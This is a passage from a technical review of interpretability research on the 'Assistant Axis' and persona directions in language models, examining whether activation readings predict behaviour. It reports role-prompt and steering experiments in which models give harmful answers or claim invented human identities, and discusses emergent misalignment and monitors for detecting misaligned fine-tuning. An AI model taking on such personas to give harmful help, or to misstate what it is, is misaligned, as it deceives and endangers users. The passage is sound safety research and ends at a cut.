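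These curves cannot show how much conversations differ from one another. At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations over every conversation that had reached that length, provided there were at least ten, and then projected the average onto the axis. An average rescaled position of 0.6 at turn 12 could mean that all 100 conversations are at 0.6, or that 60 are at 1 and 40 are at 0. In the first case, the topic moves the model by a predictable amount. In the second, the outcome depends on details of the conversation, which might include the incidental details that matter for underspecification. Plotting the individual conversations would distinguish the two cases. This would be closer to the question, though it would still measure variation in the readings rather than in what the model does.

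An average position also doesn't show how quickly a susceptible model changes persona. *Many Are My Names* identifies a set of internal features that separate immersed role-play and storytelling from the detached default assistant. When users expressed strong emotion, these features sometimes became active in the default assistant too, and its replies turned theatrical. Gemma 3 4B entered this state immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B entered it gradually over several turns. Two such models could have the same position at the end of a conversation even though one had needed much longer exposure to emotional messages to reach it.

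### Does a reading describe the persona or the prompt?

Lu and colleagues also investigated what affects a response's position on the line. They converted about 15,000 user messages for each model into embeddings, then used ridge regression (a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small) to predict the position of the model's next response. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response.

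Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept readings high. Readings were low after emotional disclosures, requests for a specific literary voice, and demands to describe inner experience, such as "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out".

The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the most recent message and not on where the model was before. The high R² for position supports the first half of this. The low R² for changes is harder to interpret, because it would be low even if the previous position had no influence. For example, if the message explains 65% of the variance in position, the rest is independent noise, and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of 0.55, the R² for the change would be about 0.10. Such a correlation is plausible when both messages come from the same conversation. A more direct test would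 measure how much adding the previous position improves a prediction of the current position from the latest message.

A reading on the assistant direction depends largely on the request. If someone asks for a rough, ironic paragraph and the model writes one, the reading drops, but the model may still be acting as the assistant by writing in the style requested. A low reading after such a request is therefore weak evidence that the persona has changed, and even weaker evidence that it is underspecified.

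One way to separate persona from prompt is to keep the last message the same and vary what comes before it. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ContextEcho* with 57 coding sessions donated by developers. They copied a session at various points, asked the model to set the coding aside, and then asked it a short question, such as what its favourite programming language is. They then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Another model scored how assistant-like each answer sounded, from 0 to 3.

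Of 23 models tested on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after filler. A model that disclaimed any preference after filler chose Python after the real session. The shift usually appeared early and did not grow with the length of the session. The models' tone and stated preferences changed, but they still identified themselves correctly.

This qualifies the finding that coding keeps a model near the assistant end. Qwen 3 32B was one of the models whose activation readings stayed in range during simulated coding chats, but the wording of its answers to personal questions shifted after all 57 real sessions, by 0.47 points on average. The two results are compatible, since a model could have a high reading while it fixes a bug and still answer the next personal question differently because of the earlier code.

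Ding and colleagues also replaced the real session with a shuffled version or an unrelated coding session, and the answers shifted by about the same amount. A large quantity of coding-session text was therefore enough to change the model's tone, and the model had not developed a new character through its history with one user. This makes the result more relevant to underspecification, because an unrelated coding session is an incidental feature of the context. If it determines whether an assistant claims to have a favourite language, then training did not settle the answer.

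The size of the effect varied greatly between models that all start out as a default assistant, so starting at the assistant end evidently does not determine how easily a model moves. On the same scale, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01. The absolute figures depend on which model does the scoring. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average shift across five families of judges was 0.04, and some judges found a shift in the opposite direction. However, every judge family ranked Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 as more susceptible than Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

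### Counting the directions in which personas differ

A position can also stay the same or change without showing what has happened to the personas as a group. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, used a statistic that does not depend on position. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security flaws, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. One explanation is that the assistant has moved toward a darker character. Costa and Vicente propose that the model also gets worse at keeping characters distinct and consistent.

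They measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry the variation between personas. It starts from one activation per persona, and finds the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal components of those activations:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If four directions have a variance of 4 each, the ratio is 16² / 64, or 4. If the variances are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total is still 16, but the ratio is 16² / 172, or about 1.5, because the personas differ mainly along one direction.

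Shifting every persona's activation by the same vector does not change the participation ratio. Let *xᵢ* be the activation for persona *i*, *m* the mean over all personas, and *s* the shift, for example ten units toward the role-play end of the Assistant Axis. The variances depend only on each persona's difference from the mean, and (*xᵢ* + *s*) − (*m* + *s*) = *xᵢ* − *m*. The ten-unit shift would still change every assistant distance measured from the original default by ten units. A drop in the ratio must therefore come from a change in the personas' positions relative to each other.

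Costa and Vicente gave 1,000 persona prompts to three versions of Qwen3-235B: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned on secure code as a control. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, after each of the 94 layers. At the final layer, the insecure version's participation ratio was 10.5% below the original's, and the drop was about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. Averaged over all layers, the difference from the control was 0.52 points, so the effect is small except near the output. Each fine-tuned version also came from a single training run, and another run might give a different figure.

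The insecure version also gave less stable answers when it repeated a question in the same role, which is closer to what underspecification means. The participation ratio compares different personas using activations from before the model starts writing, so it does not measure how much one persona's responses vary. Applying the same formula to many responses from a single persona would still not measure the size of that variation. If every response moved twice as far from the persona's average, each variance would quadruple, and the numerator and denominator would both grow sixteenfold, leaving the ratio unchanged. The sum of the variances, λ₁ + λ₂ + …, would increase, but it would also count harmless differences in wording and topic.

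## Does the distance predict what a model does?

Lu and colleagues tested whether position on their axis predicts later harmful answers, but not whether it predicts how much a persona's answers vary. Their experiment is the most direct evidence that distance from the assistant direction predicts something about what a model will do. Studies of other directions help show how much of such a prediction comes from the persona and how much from the prompt.

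### Harmful answers on the second turn

To get replies at many positions along the axis, Lu and colleagues combined system prompts for 275 roles with 10 questions unrelated to the role, which gave 2,750 opening turns per model. They then continued each conversation with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to make a ransomware attack succeed, so each model gave 1.21 million second replies. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether a reply was harmful. In a check on 200 samples, it agreed with a human 91.6% of the time.

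The position came from the first reply, before the harmful question appeared. This strengthens the design because the position could not simply reflect harmful text in the reply that the judge graded.

Second replies tended to be harmful more often when the first reply was further from the assistant end. The correlation between the first reply's position and the share of harmful second replies was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so position accounts for 15% to 27% of the variance in that share. If both quantities were roughly normally distributed, then out of two opening turns picked at random, the one whose first reply was further from the assistant end would have the higher share of harmful second replies 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

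The ten opening turns for each role are not independent, because they share a character. Treating all 2,750 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.42 for the lowest correlation. Treating each role as a single observation widens it to about 0.28 to 0.49. The correlation is above zero under either assumption, but the estimate is less precise than it would be with 2,750 independent conversations.

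Harm is easier to predict from a position near the assistant end than from a distant one. Opening turns near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. This is consistent with the models' default behavior. When Lu and colleagues asked questions from the same dataset with no role prompt, 0.5% to 4.5% of the answers were harmful. Further out, the rate depended on the character, as with the angel and the demon, which lie at similar distances. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the assistant persona allows a model to take on harmful traits, and note that some of the other personas are harmless.

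### Why harm is a poor stand-in for underspecification

If harm rates are uniformly low near the assistant and varied further out, that doesn't support the proposal that distant personas are less determined. The rates vary between characters that the prompts asked for, not within one character's answers to the same question.

A persona can also be harmful and fully determined. Suppose a persona answers a harmful question with probability *p* and refuses it otherwise. Its disagreement score on that question is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for an assistant that always refuses, 0.5 for a persona that complies half the time, and 0 again for a demon that always complies. Disagreement rises with harm only while *p* is below one half. If most personas are in that range, the harm rate could be a rough guide to disagreement, but it would overstate disagreement for the most harmful ones.

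Another problem with using these rates is that each one pools 440 different questions. A persona with a rate of 50% could be undecided about every question, or it could always answer the same 220 and always refuse the other 220, which would leave nothing undetermined. The experiment's raw data could distinguish these cases, since each role faced each harmful question after ten different, irrelevant openings.

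### The prompt can drive both measurements

The role prompt comes before both replies, so it can affect the first reply's position along the axis and the harmfulness of the second reply. Prompting a model to be a demon could lower that position and raise the rate of harmful answers even if the position itself had no effect on the answers.

A common cause of this kind could easily produce a correlation of the observed size. For example, if someone rated how menacing each role prompt is, the ratings might correlate at 0.7 with distance and 0.6 with harm. If the prompt's menace were the only link between distance and harm, the two would then correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

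Readings of other traits follow the prompt closely. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) built a chat interface that shows users how strongly Llama 3.1 8B is expressing six traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. To validate the scores, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write system prompts that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 10, with ten prompts per level. They computed each score by projecting the activation at the last token of the user's message onto the trait's direction. The R² between the requested level and the score was at least 0.90 for every trait.

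This is a much closer fit than the 15% to 27% in the harm experiment, but it was measured against the level requested in the prompt, not against what the model then wrote. Three people also checked a sample of 60 prompts, and their ratings were off by about one point on average, but they too rated only the prompts. Karny and colleagues took the reading before the model began its reply. Their result shows that an instruction to be empathetic can be clearly detected in the activations, but it doesn't establish how empathetic the reply is.

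The wording of a question can have a similar effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations on the evaluation questions before narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Activations recorded before the training could not contain the change it caused. They may have reflected what each question was about, or a tendency the model already had when answering it. In either case, predicting which questions will draw bad answers is different from detecting that the model's persona has changed.

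The assistant distance may still be a useful warning even if it and the model's behavior merely share a common cause. But it adds little for an observer who can read the system prompt and already knows whether it asks for an angel or a demon. The distance is most useful for monitoring when the prompt doesn't make the character obvious, as in the long emotional conversations where Lu and colleagues saw models drift.

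### A prediction that mostly disappeared

Comparing nearly identical prompts is one way to test whether a reading predicts behaviour independently of the prompt. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) does this for the realization effect, a pattern in human gambling. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of a share they still hold, and less risk after a loss they have settled.

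Walsh and Barkett wrote pairs of prompts that described the same kind of situation, one with the outcome still open and one with it closed. The topics included investments, budgets, academic results and casinos. They ran 756 of these pairs through Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the mean activation for the open prompts from the mean for the closed ones, the same kind of subtraction that produces the Assistant Axis. They used a separate set of 324 casino and finance pairs to study behaviour. For each prompt, the model chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs (CHF) and a risk level from 1 to 5.

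The direction tracked whether an outcome was open or closed. The closed version had the higher projection, as expected, in 91.1% of the held-out validation pairs and 80.6% of the casino and finance pairs. The question was whether a higher projection also went with a different choice.

| Comparison | Wager | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one standard deviation of projection, across all prompts | +84.44 CHF (p < 0.00001) | +0.136 (p = 0.021) |
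| The same effect after controls | +5.21 CHF (p = 0.776) | +0.134 (p = 0.053) |
| Correlation between differences within matched pairs | 0.072 | 0.001 |

Without controls, the projection seems to predict the wager well, but about 94% of the effect disappeared when Walsh and Barkett controlled for the prompt's role in its pair, its topic, the amount of money, whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, and which language model had written the prompt. If prompts about large sums, for example, tend to have higher projections and also draw larger bets, then projections and bets will be correlated even if the model's bet has nothing to do with whether the outcome is closed.

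The effect on the risk level hardly changed after controls, but it was small and no longer quite significant. The matched pairs are a stricter test. For each pair, Walsh and Barkett compared the difference in projection between the closed and open versions with the difference in the model's choices. Pairs with a larger gap in projection did not show a reliably larger gap in either the wager or the risk level.

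This test can miss a consistent effect of closing an outcome on the model's choices. If closing the outcome raised every projection by 100 units and every wager by 50 CHF, the differences would be the same for every pair, so there would be no variation to correlate. Controlling for the prompt's role in its pair has a similar limitation, because it removes the average difference between open and closed prompts. Both analyses therefore test whether the strength of the signal matters beyond whether the outcome is open or closed.

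Differences are also noisier than the scores they come from. If wagers had a reliability of 0.8 and the two wagers in a pair had a correlation of 0.7, the difference between them would have a reliability of only (0.8 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.7), or 0.33. This would shrink a true correlation of 0.125 to the observed 0.072, even if the projections contained no error. The sample is also consistent with a weak relationship, since the 95% interval for all 324 pairs runs from about −0.04 to 0.18. A correlation as strong as 0.39 would fit these data only if noise in the wagers were hiding most of it.

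The study also doesn't show that the assistant distance would fail the same test. It used one small model, and the direction separated the casino and finance prompts only about a third as widely as the validation prompts. A persona also affects nearly everything about a reply, whereas a settled loss is one detail in a story, so the assistant direction may be more closely related to behaviour. But the study does show that a direction can identify what its designers intended, correlate with behaviour across prompts at p < 0.00001, and still predict almost nothing about behaviour once the prompts are comparable. The published correlations between assistant distance and harm are also across prompts. The nearest equivalent to a matched-pair test would compare two opening turns with the same role and check whether the one nearer the assistant leads to fewer harmful answers.

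### Sounding generous and being generous

Predicting behaviour also requires deciding what counts as behaviour. A judge's rating of a reply may depend on the reply's tone, which the assistant direction also partly tracks. Sun and Zhang separated tone from choices by having Qwen 2.5-7B play economic games in which it named an amount of money or chose whether to cooperate. They recorded the model's decision, GPT-4.1-mini's rating of the reply's altruism, and the projection onto their altruism vector.

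When only the prompt varied, the three measures broadly agreed. Sun and Zhang sampled 50 replies per game under each of eleven conditions: five prefixes that encouraged altruism, five that encouraged self-interest, and no prefix. The altruistic prefixes led to higher projections, higher ratings and more generous choices, such as giving away more in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to split $100. Games in which these prefixes produced higher ratings also had higher projections.

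Some of this agreement was likely from the start. GPT-4.1-mini also rated the responses used to build the altruism vector, so any quirk in how it rates altruism could affect both the projection and the later ratings. The comparison is also between prompts, so the prefix could drive all three measures, just as a role prompt could in the harm experiment. Sun and Zhang describe the link between projections and choices using group averages, which don't show whether higher projections go with giving more money among replies to the same prompt.

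The measures came apart when Sun and Zhang added the vector to the model's activations as it wrote. Adding a multiple β of a vector *x* to an activation *a* changes its projection by a known amount:

(*a* + β*x*) · *x* = *a* · *x* + β|*x*|²

The intervention therefore raises the projection as β increases, regardless of what the model does. In the Apology Game, the model chooses how much to pay a player who lost $100 because of it. Between β = 0 and β = 5, the altruism rating tripled, while the payment rose by only 50%.

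The contrast was sharper with a vector for forgiveness. In one game, the model decided how much money to entrust to a partner who had already betrayed it. As β increased, the judge rated the model's replies as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving. Sun and Zhang found that the strongly steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of about $30 as a first step. Without steering, its replies more often expressed sympathy for the partner's difficulties and focused on what it could gain by investing. The same reversal appeared in two other games, one about costly punishment and one about choosing partners.

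Steering is an artificial intervention, and ordinary prompts may not cause such a large gap. Still, the forgiveness result is a reason to be careful about what the assistant distance predicts, because a judge might mistake a theatrical style for a change in what the model would do. Judgments of harmful answers are less prone to this mistake, because DeepSeek-V3 had to decide whether a reply contained enough information to be dangerous. A test of underspecification would be more reliable if it also used answers with concrete content, such as an amount of money or a choice between two options.

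### Predictions between models

All the comparisons so far have been between prompts or replies within one model. A developer may instead want to know whether one version of a model has a less determined persona than another. Most of the evidence on whether the distance predicts differences between models comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

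Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report the most successful example in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tracked how far each one moved along seven trait directions. They tested their monitor on 468 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from three datasets that they had not used to build it. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous cases and raised a false alarm in 2.0% of the harmless ones.

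However, as with the angel and demon characters, the size of the movement was not enough to identify the dangerous models. On a fourth dataset, with matched dangerous and harmless versions, Nghiem and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning could also move a model a long way. The pattern across all seven directions still distinguished the dangerous models from the harmless ones.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that its monitor detects significant movement at about the same point in training as the model's responses become measurably misaligned. The monitor therefore gives little early warning, though it may take fewer resources than testing behaviour repeatedly. The paper also reviews other methods that read a model's internals. It finds that none has a reported null test, which would show how often the method detects drift in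 a model that hasn't changed, and that none has had its readings compared with a series of known amounts of behavioural change. Without that comparison, an observer can't tell whether twice the movement means twice the change in behaviour.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) give another reason the size of the movement can mislead. They fine-tuned 24 copies of the base model Qwen3-8B-Base, each to show a different trait, and gave every copy the same 50 neutral prompts. For each copy, they took the average difference between its activations and the base model's. A single shift shared by all 24 copies made up 52% of the length of each difference. Much of the movement was therefore common to fine-tuning on any of these traits.

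A shared shift can make very different models look alike. If two differences of length one each have a component of 0.52 in the shared direction and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.27. Unrelated directions normally have a cosine near zero. Hunter and colleagues found a positive cosine for all 276 pairs of copies, including pairs trained on traits that should be opposites, such as caring about people and acquiring resources. After they removed the shared shift, the supposed opposites still pointed no further apart than random pairs.

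They then looked in the activations for the main patterns in behaviour. Factor analysis, which psychologists use to find groups of traits that rise and fall together, had found six groups in the behaviour. Only one of them, empathy, reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain. Two models could therefore differ consistently in their behaviour without a corresponding difference in these activation measurements.

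This part of the study used an earlier version of the data, and a later version of the behavioural analysis found three groups of traits instead of six. Neutral prompts may also be a poor way to find a trait such as spitefulness, because nothing in them would elicit it. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the large shared shift than about whether models represent the behavioural groups.

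Another finding from Hunter and colleagues is more favourable to the proposal. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a chat model, on examples of one trait at a time and measured how its other traits changed. Whichever trait they targeted, the chat model tended to move back toward its base model. Across 24 traits, the average change had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base and chat versions. The fine-tuned models claimed to be sentient more often, refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. Training on data that targeted no trait moved the model in a similar direction, though the correlation was weaker (0.43).

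Hunter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may undo some of the character that post-training gave the model. If so, a fine-tuned model might be further from the assistant end and its behaviour less settled by training, as the proposal requires. But they measured average trait scores, not how much answers varied, and did not measure where these models fall along an assistant direction.

In each of three models, the assistant distance alone has so far predicted differences in harmful answers between prompts. Testing the proposal would also start with a comparison between prompts, because it concerns different personas of the same model, but the outcome would have to be how much each persona's answers vary. The harm correlations can't support a ranking of models, because each model has its own axis and the correlations only hold within a model. Even if more distant personas were more harmful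 in both Gemma and Llama, the model whose personas are further away on average could still be the less harmful of the two.

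## Does steering prove that the direction is the right one?

A model's position along a direction can correlate with its behaviour because the prompt affects both. Steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the model's activations, rules out this explanation because the prompt stays the same. Steering experiments give good evidence that the Assistant Axis affects which character a model plays. They give much weaker evidence that position along the axis is a good measurement, because adding a direction can change a behaviour even if position along that direction doesn't track it.

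### Steering away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues steered their three chat models at every token in a middle layer, scaling the strength to the typical length of each model's activations in ordinary chats. They chose 50 roles near the assistant end of the axis, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, which the models normally play while still calling themselves an AI. They tested each role with four system prompts and five questions, such as "What is your name?", for a total of 1,000 combinations. DeepSeek-V3 then classified the speaker in each response as the assistant or someone else.

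Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to take on a new identity, but they differed in what they became:

- Llama changed identity most often, and was about equally likely to become a human or a nonhuman, such as a program with an invented name.
- Gemma rarely claimed to be human and usually became something nonhuman.
- Qwen claimed to be human most often, and made up a past to match.

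For example, when Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. When steered in the role of a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, and under stronger steering it claimed to be "C-17", who prays to a god of code. Strong steering also made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

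Steering away therefore makes a model more susceptible to role prompts, since the same prompt moves it further from its default. But a role prompt asks the model to change character. To support the proposal, steering would also have to make the model more sensitive to things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two options. Very strong steering might reduce that sensitivity, because a model that sounds like the same oracle in every role may give more uniform answers. The test also relied on questions about identity, which may be a poor guide to the rest of a model's behaviour.

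### Steering toward the assistant

Lu and colleagues also steered models toward the assistant, using 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a role prompt for a character likely to answer it. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Steering significantly reduced this rate. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models, because most replies still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice. Llama, for instance, suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

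Some harmless replies don't seem to address the question. When Qwen was playing a criminal, its steered reply to a question about finding victims turned into general advice about hiring staff. So a lower rate of harmful answers doesn't necessarily mean that steering has restored the assistant's values.

Yoo and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen with a different role prompt, a different judge and nine languages other than English. The model gave clear, useful help with harmful requests 51.1% of the time without steering, 22.9% with strong steering toward the assistant, and 57.7% with steering away from it.

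Any large push to the activations might disrupt role-play, whatever its direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested this kind of explanation for directions that represent other behaviours. Steering along the learned directions had an average effect of 0.124 on the paper's measure. The effect was close to zero for random directions of the same length, for directions computed from examples with shuffled labels, and for directions that disrupted unrelated prompts by the same amount. The effect was therefore specific to the learned directions, but according to the paper, this does not make any of them the unique representation of its behaviour.

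The Assistant Axis also affects base models, so its effect does not depend entirely on post-training. Lu and colleagues used the axis from chat models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Base models don't follow instructions, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions of each at every steering strength. When steered toward the assistant end, the models described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The speakers in the completions also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful.

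This adds causal evidence that a persona's position on the axis does not simply reflect how much post-training it has received.

### A floor on the projection

Ordinary steering shifts every activation, including those already at the assistant end. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection is too low:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection of the activation *h* onto the unit-length axis *v*, and τ is the threshold. Despite its name, the cap sets a lower limit on the projection. For example, if τ is 3 and the projection is 4, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and the projection rises to 3.

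The researchers set the floor, τ, at the 25th percentile of the projections of 912,000 sample responses, which came from the default assistant and many other characters. Percentiles normally count up from the lowest value, which here would be the response furthest from the assistant. If this one was counted that way, the floor would lie well within the role-play range and affect only a quarter of the samples.

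Lu and colleagues evidently counted percentiles from the assistant end instead. They write that the average assistant response lies at about the 25th percentile, and they call the 1st percentile a stricter cap, which is true only if the 1st percentile is a higher floor. Counting from the assistant end also fits the finding by Yoo and colleagues that Qwen's default state is above this floor in English but below it in 30 other languages. The cap therefore keeps activations from falling below roughly the level of a typical assistant response, and about three-quarters of the sample responses fall below that level.

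This is compatible with the default assistant's extreme position among the role vectors. Each role vector is an average of responses, and individual responses are more spread out than the averages, so many responses can lie beyond the assistant's average.

Capping helped only when Lu and colleagues applied it to several layers at once. The best settings used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. These settings reduced harmful answers under role prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

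The reduction is relative, so cutting a harmful-answer rate of between 65% and 89% by 60% would still leave 26% to 35% of answers harmful. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold partly based on results from these tests, so the same settings might do slightly worse on new prompts.

Capping can also stop the projection from tracking the model's persona. When Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation in which Qwen plays an information broker with capping, Qwen still took on the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives. The cap kept its projection in the assistant's range throughout, so someone who saw only the projection would have missed that Qwen was playing a broker.

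### Why steering and measuring can disagree

Steering tests what happens when a researcher moves an activation along a direction. A measurement depends on how activations naturally vary along that direction, and much of this variation may be unrelated to the behaviour.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the behaviour depends only on *h*₁. Adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) always raises *h*₁ by 0.6, so steering works every time. Projecting the activation onto the same direction gives 0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂. If *h*₂ is independent of *h*₁ and has three times its standard deviation, the correlation between this projection and the behaviour is only 0.24.

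A direction can also track a behaviour well even if steering along it doesn't change that behaviour, just as warming a thermometer's bulb raises the reading but doesn't heat the room. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found an example in Llama 3.3 70B. To score 406 fictional characters on the Big Five traits (extraversion, emotional stability, conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness), they had the model answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each character. They then recorded the model's activations on prompts describing the characters and used linear regression to find a direction for each trait. The directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of the traits.

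To test steering, Frising and Balcells had the model pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, five typical of extraverts and five of introverts. Directions computed from the average activation over the prompt shifted its choices as intended. Directions computed from the prompt's last token did not steer reliably, even though directions of this type had separated the adjectives. When the prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength. Steering also hardly changed open-ended answers, though the researchers judged these by inspection.

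Steering can work despite a character description, since Lu and colleagues used it to reduce harmful answers under role prompts in the same model. The results may differ because they steered at every token, while Frising and Balcells steered only at the last token of the input. The personality study is better evidence that how accurately a direction measures a trait doesn't determine how strongly steering along it changes the model's behavior.

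*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. A linear probe predicted the model's approach to risk (R² = 0.795) slightly better than its deference (R² = 0.737), but steering redirected its deference and not its approach to risk.

Ding and colleagues tested steering along the Assistant Axis itself in Qwen 3 32B, whose answers to personal questions sound less like an assistant after a long coding session. They measured how far the session had lowered the model's projection onto the axis, then steered it back at layer 32 by 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that amount. The projection recovered smoothly as the steering increased, but the answers' score for sounding like an assistant fell by 0.24 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

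The rank correlation between projection and score was −0.80, but with only four doses, a random ordering would give a value at least this negative one time in six. The experiment therefore doesn't show that steering made the answers worse. Ding and colleagues also did not check whether steering made the text less fluent, which could have affected the scores. Still, steering restored the projection without restoring the behaviour they were measuring.

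### Directions that steering cannot tell apart

Even when steering works, a different direction might work just as well. Lu and colleagues repeated their steering experiments with the first principal component of the role vectors instead of the axis. The effects on role-play and harmful answers were similar, although capping along this component reduced harmful answers less. Yoo and colleagues compared the English axis with axes extracted in each of their nine test languages. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis led to harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis.

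Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect such ties. Let *o* be the scores (called logits) that the model assigns to every possible next token. For a small push of size α along a vector *v*,

*o*(*h* + α*v*) ≈ *o*(*h*) + α*Jv*

where *J*, the Jacobian, is a matrix that shows how much each score changes when each coordinate of the activation changes slightly. Now suppose that another vector, *v*₀, has no effect on the scores, so *Jv*₀ = 0. Then

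*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

To first order, adding any multiple of *v*₀ to *v* therefore doesn't change the effect of steering, so infinitely many directions have the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath do not discuss distances, but we can infer a consequence for them. The two vectors can give different readings of the same activation:

⟨*h*, *v* + *v*₀⟩ = ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ + ⟨*h*, *v*₀⟩

For example, suppose that the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, with *v* = (1, 0) and *v*₀ = (0, 2).

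| Response | Activation | Reading along *v* | Reading along *v* + *v*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |

If higher readings mean closer to the assistant, B is closer when measured with *v*, but A is closer when measured with *v* + *v*₀. Dividing the second set of readings by the vector's length would not change their order. Steering cannot show which ranking is right, because both vectors have the same effect on the output.

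The size of this problem in real models is uncertain. The extra term changes distances only if activations vary along *v*₀. If ⟨*h*, *v*₀⟩ is the same for every response, the term is constant and cancels when we subtract one projection from another. The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, so *v*₀ would have to be inert for every prompt under study. Models have more possible tokens than activation coordinates, so an exactly inert direction need not exist, though nearly inert ones may be common.

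Venkatesh and Kurapath tried to estimate how many directions are inert in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Across 200 prompts, the activations varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen. They acknowledge that they did not verify that these are the directions that affect the output. Variation along the remaining directions is also too small to change the distance much, so these figures don't show that the distance is unreliable.

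### Did the equivalent vectors do anything?

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested whether different vectors have the same effect. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they found one vector by subtracting average activations and another by taking the first principal component. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, so some pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. They then steered with each vector and scored the resulting text with automatic classifiers.

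The differences in effect were all below 0.27 in absolute Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat values below 0.2 as negligible, but two of the ten pairs exceeded 0.2 (0.230 for formality in Llama and 0.252 for politeness in Qwen).

Two vectors can also have the same effect because neither changes the trait. This may have happened for sentiment in Llama, where the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but differed in effect by only 0.19. If one vector made the text more positive, we might expect a vector pointing partly the other way to make it less positive.

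Venkatesh and Kurapath state that their vectors reliably shift traits as intended, and they plot the classifier scores at steering strengths from 0 to 3. They do not tabulate how far each trait moved from its unsteered level, which readers would need to judge whether a difference of 0.2 is small by comparison. Steering substantially changed the model's next-token scores, but this doesn't show that it changed the intended traits.

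In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors at right angles to *v*. The classifiers found little difference, with an average *d* of 0.119 in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen. But when they measured Qwen's next-token scores directly, they found that adding such a vector moved the scores by 40.9 to 118.2 units, depending on the trait, compared with 43.7 to 113.1 for steering with *v* itself. The random vectors therefore changed Qwen's output about as much as ordinary steering did, but in ways that the trait classifiers mostly did not detect.

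The effects also varied between prompts. In a test of different topics and genres, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, even on the familiar kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but a value that high is hard to reconcile with equivalence. Their derivation gives good reason not to treat successful steering as proof that a direction is unique, but their experiments are weaker evidence of how often very different directions have the same effect on a trait.

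### An overlap that was not responsible

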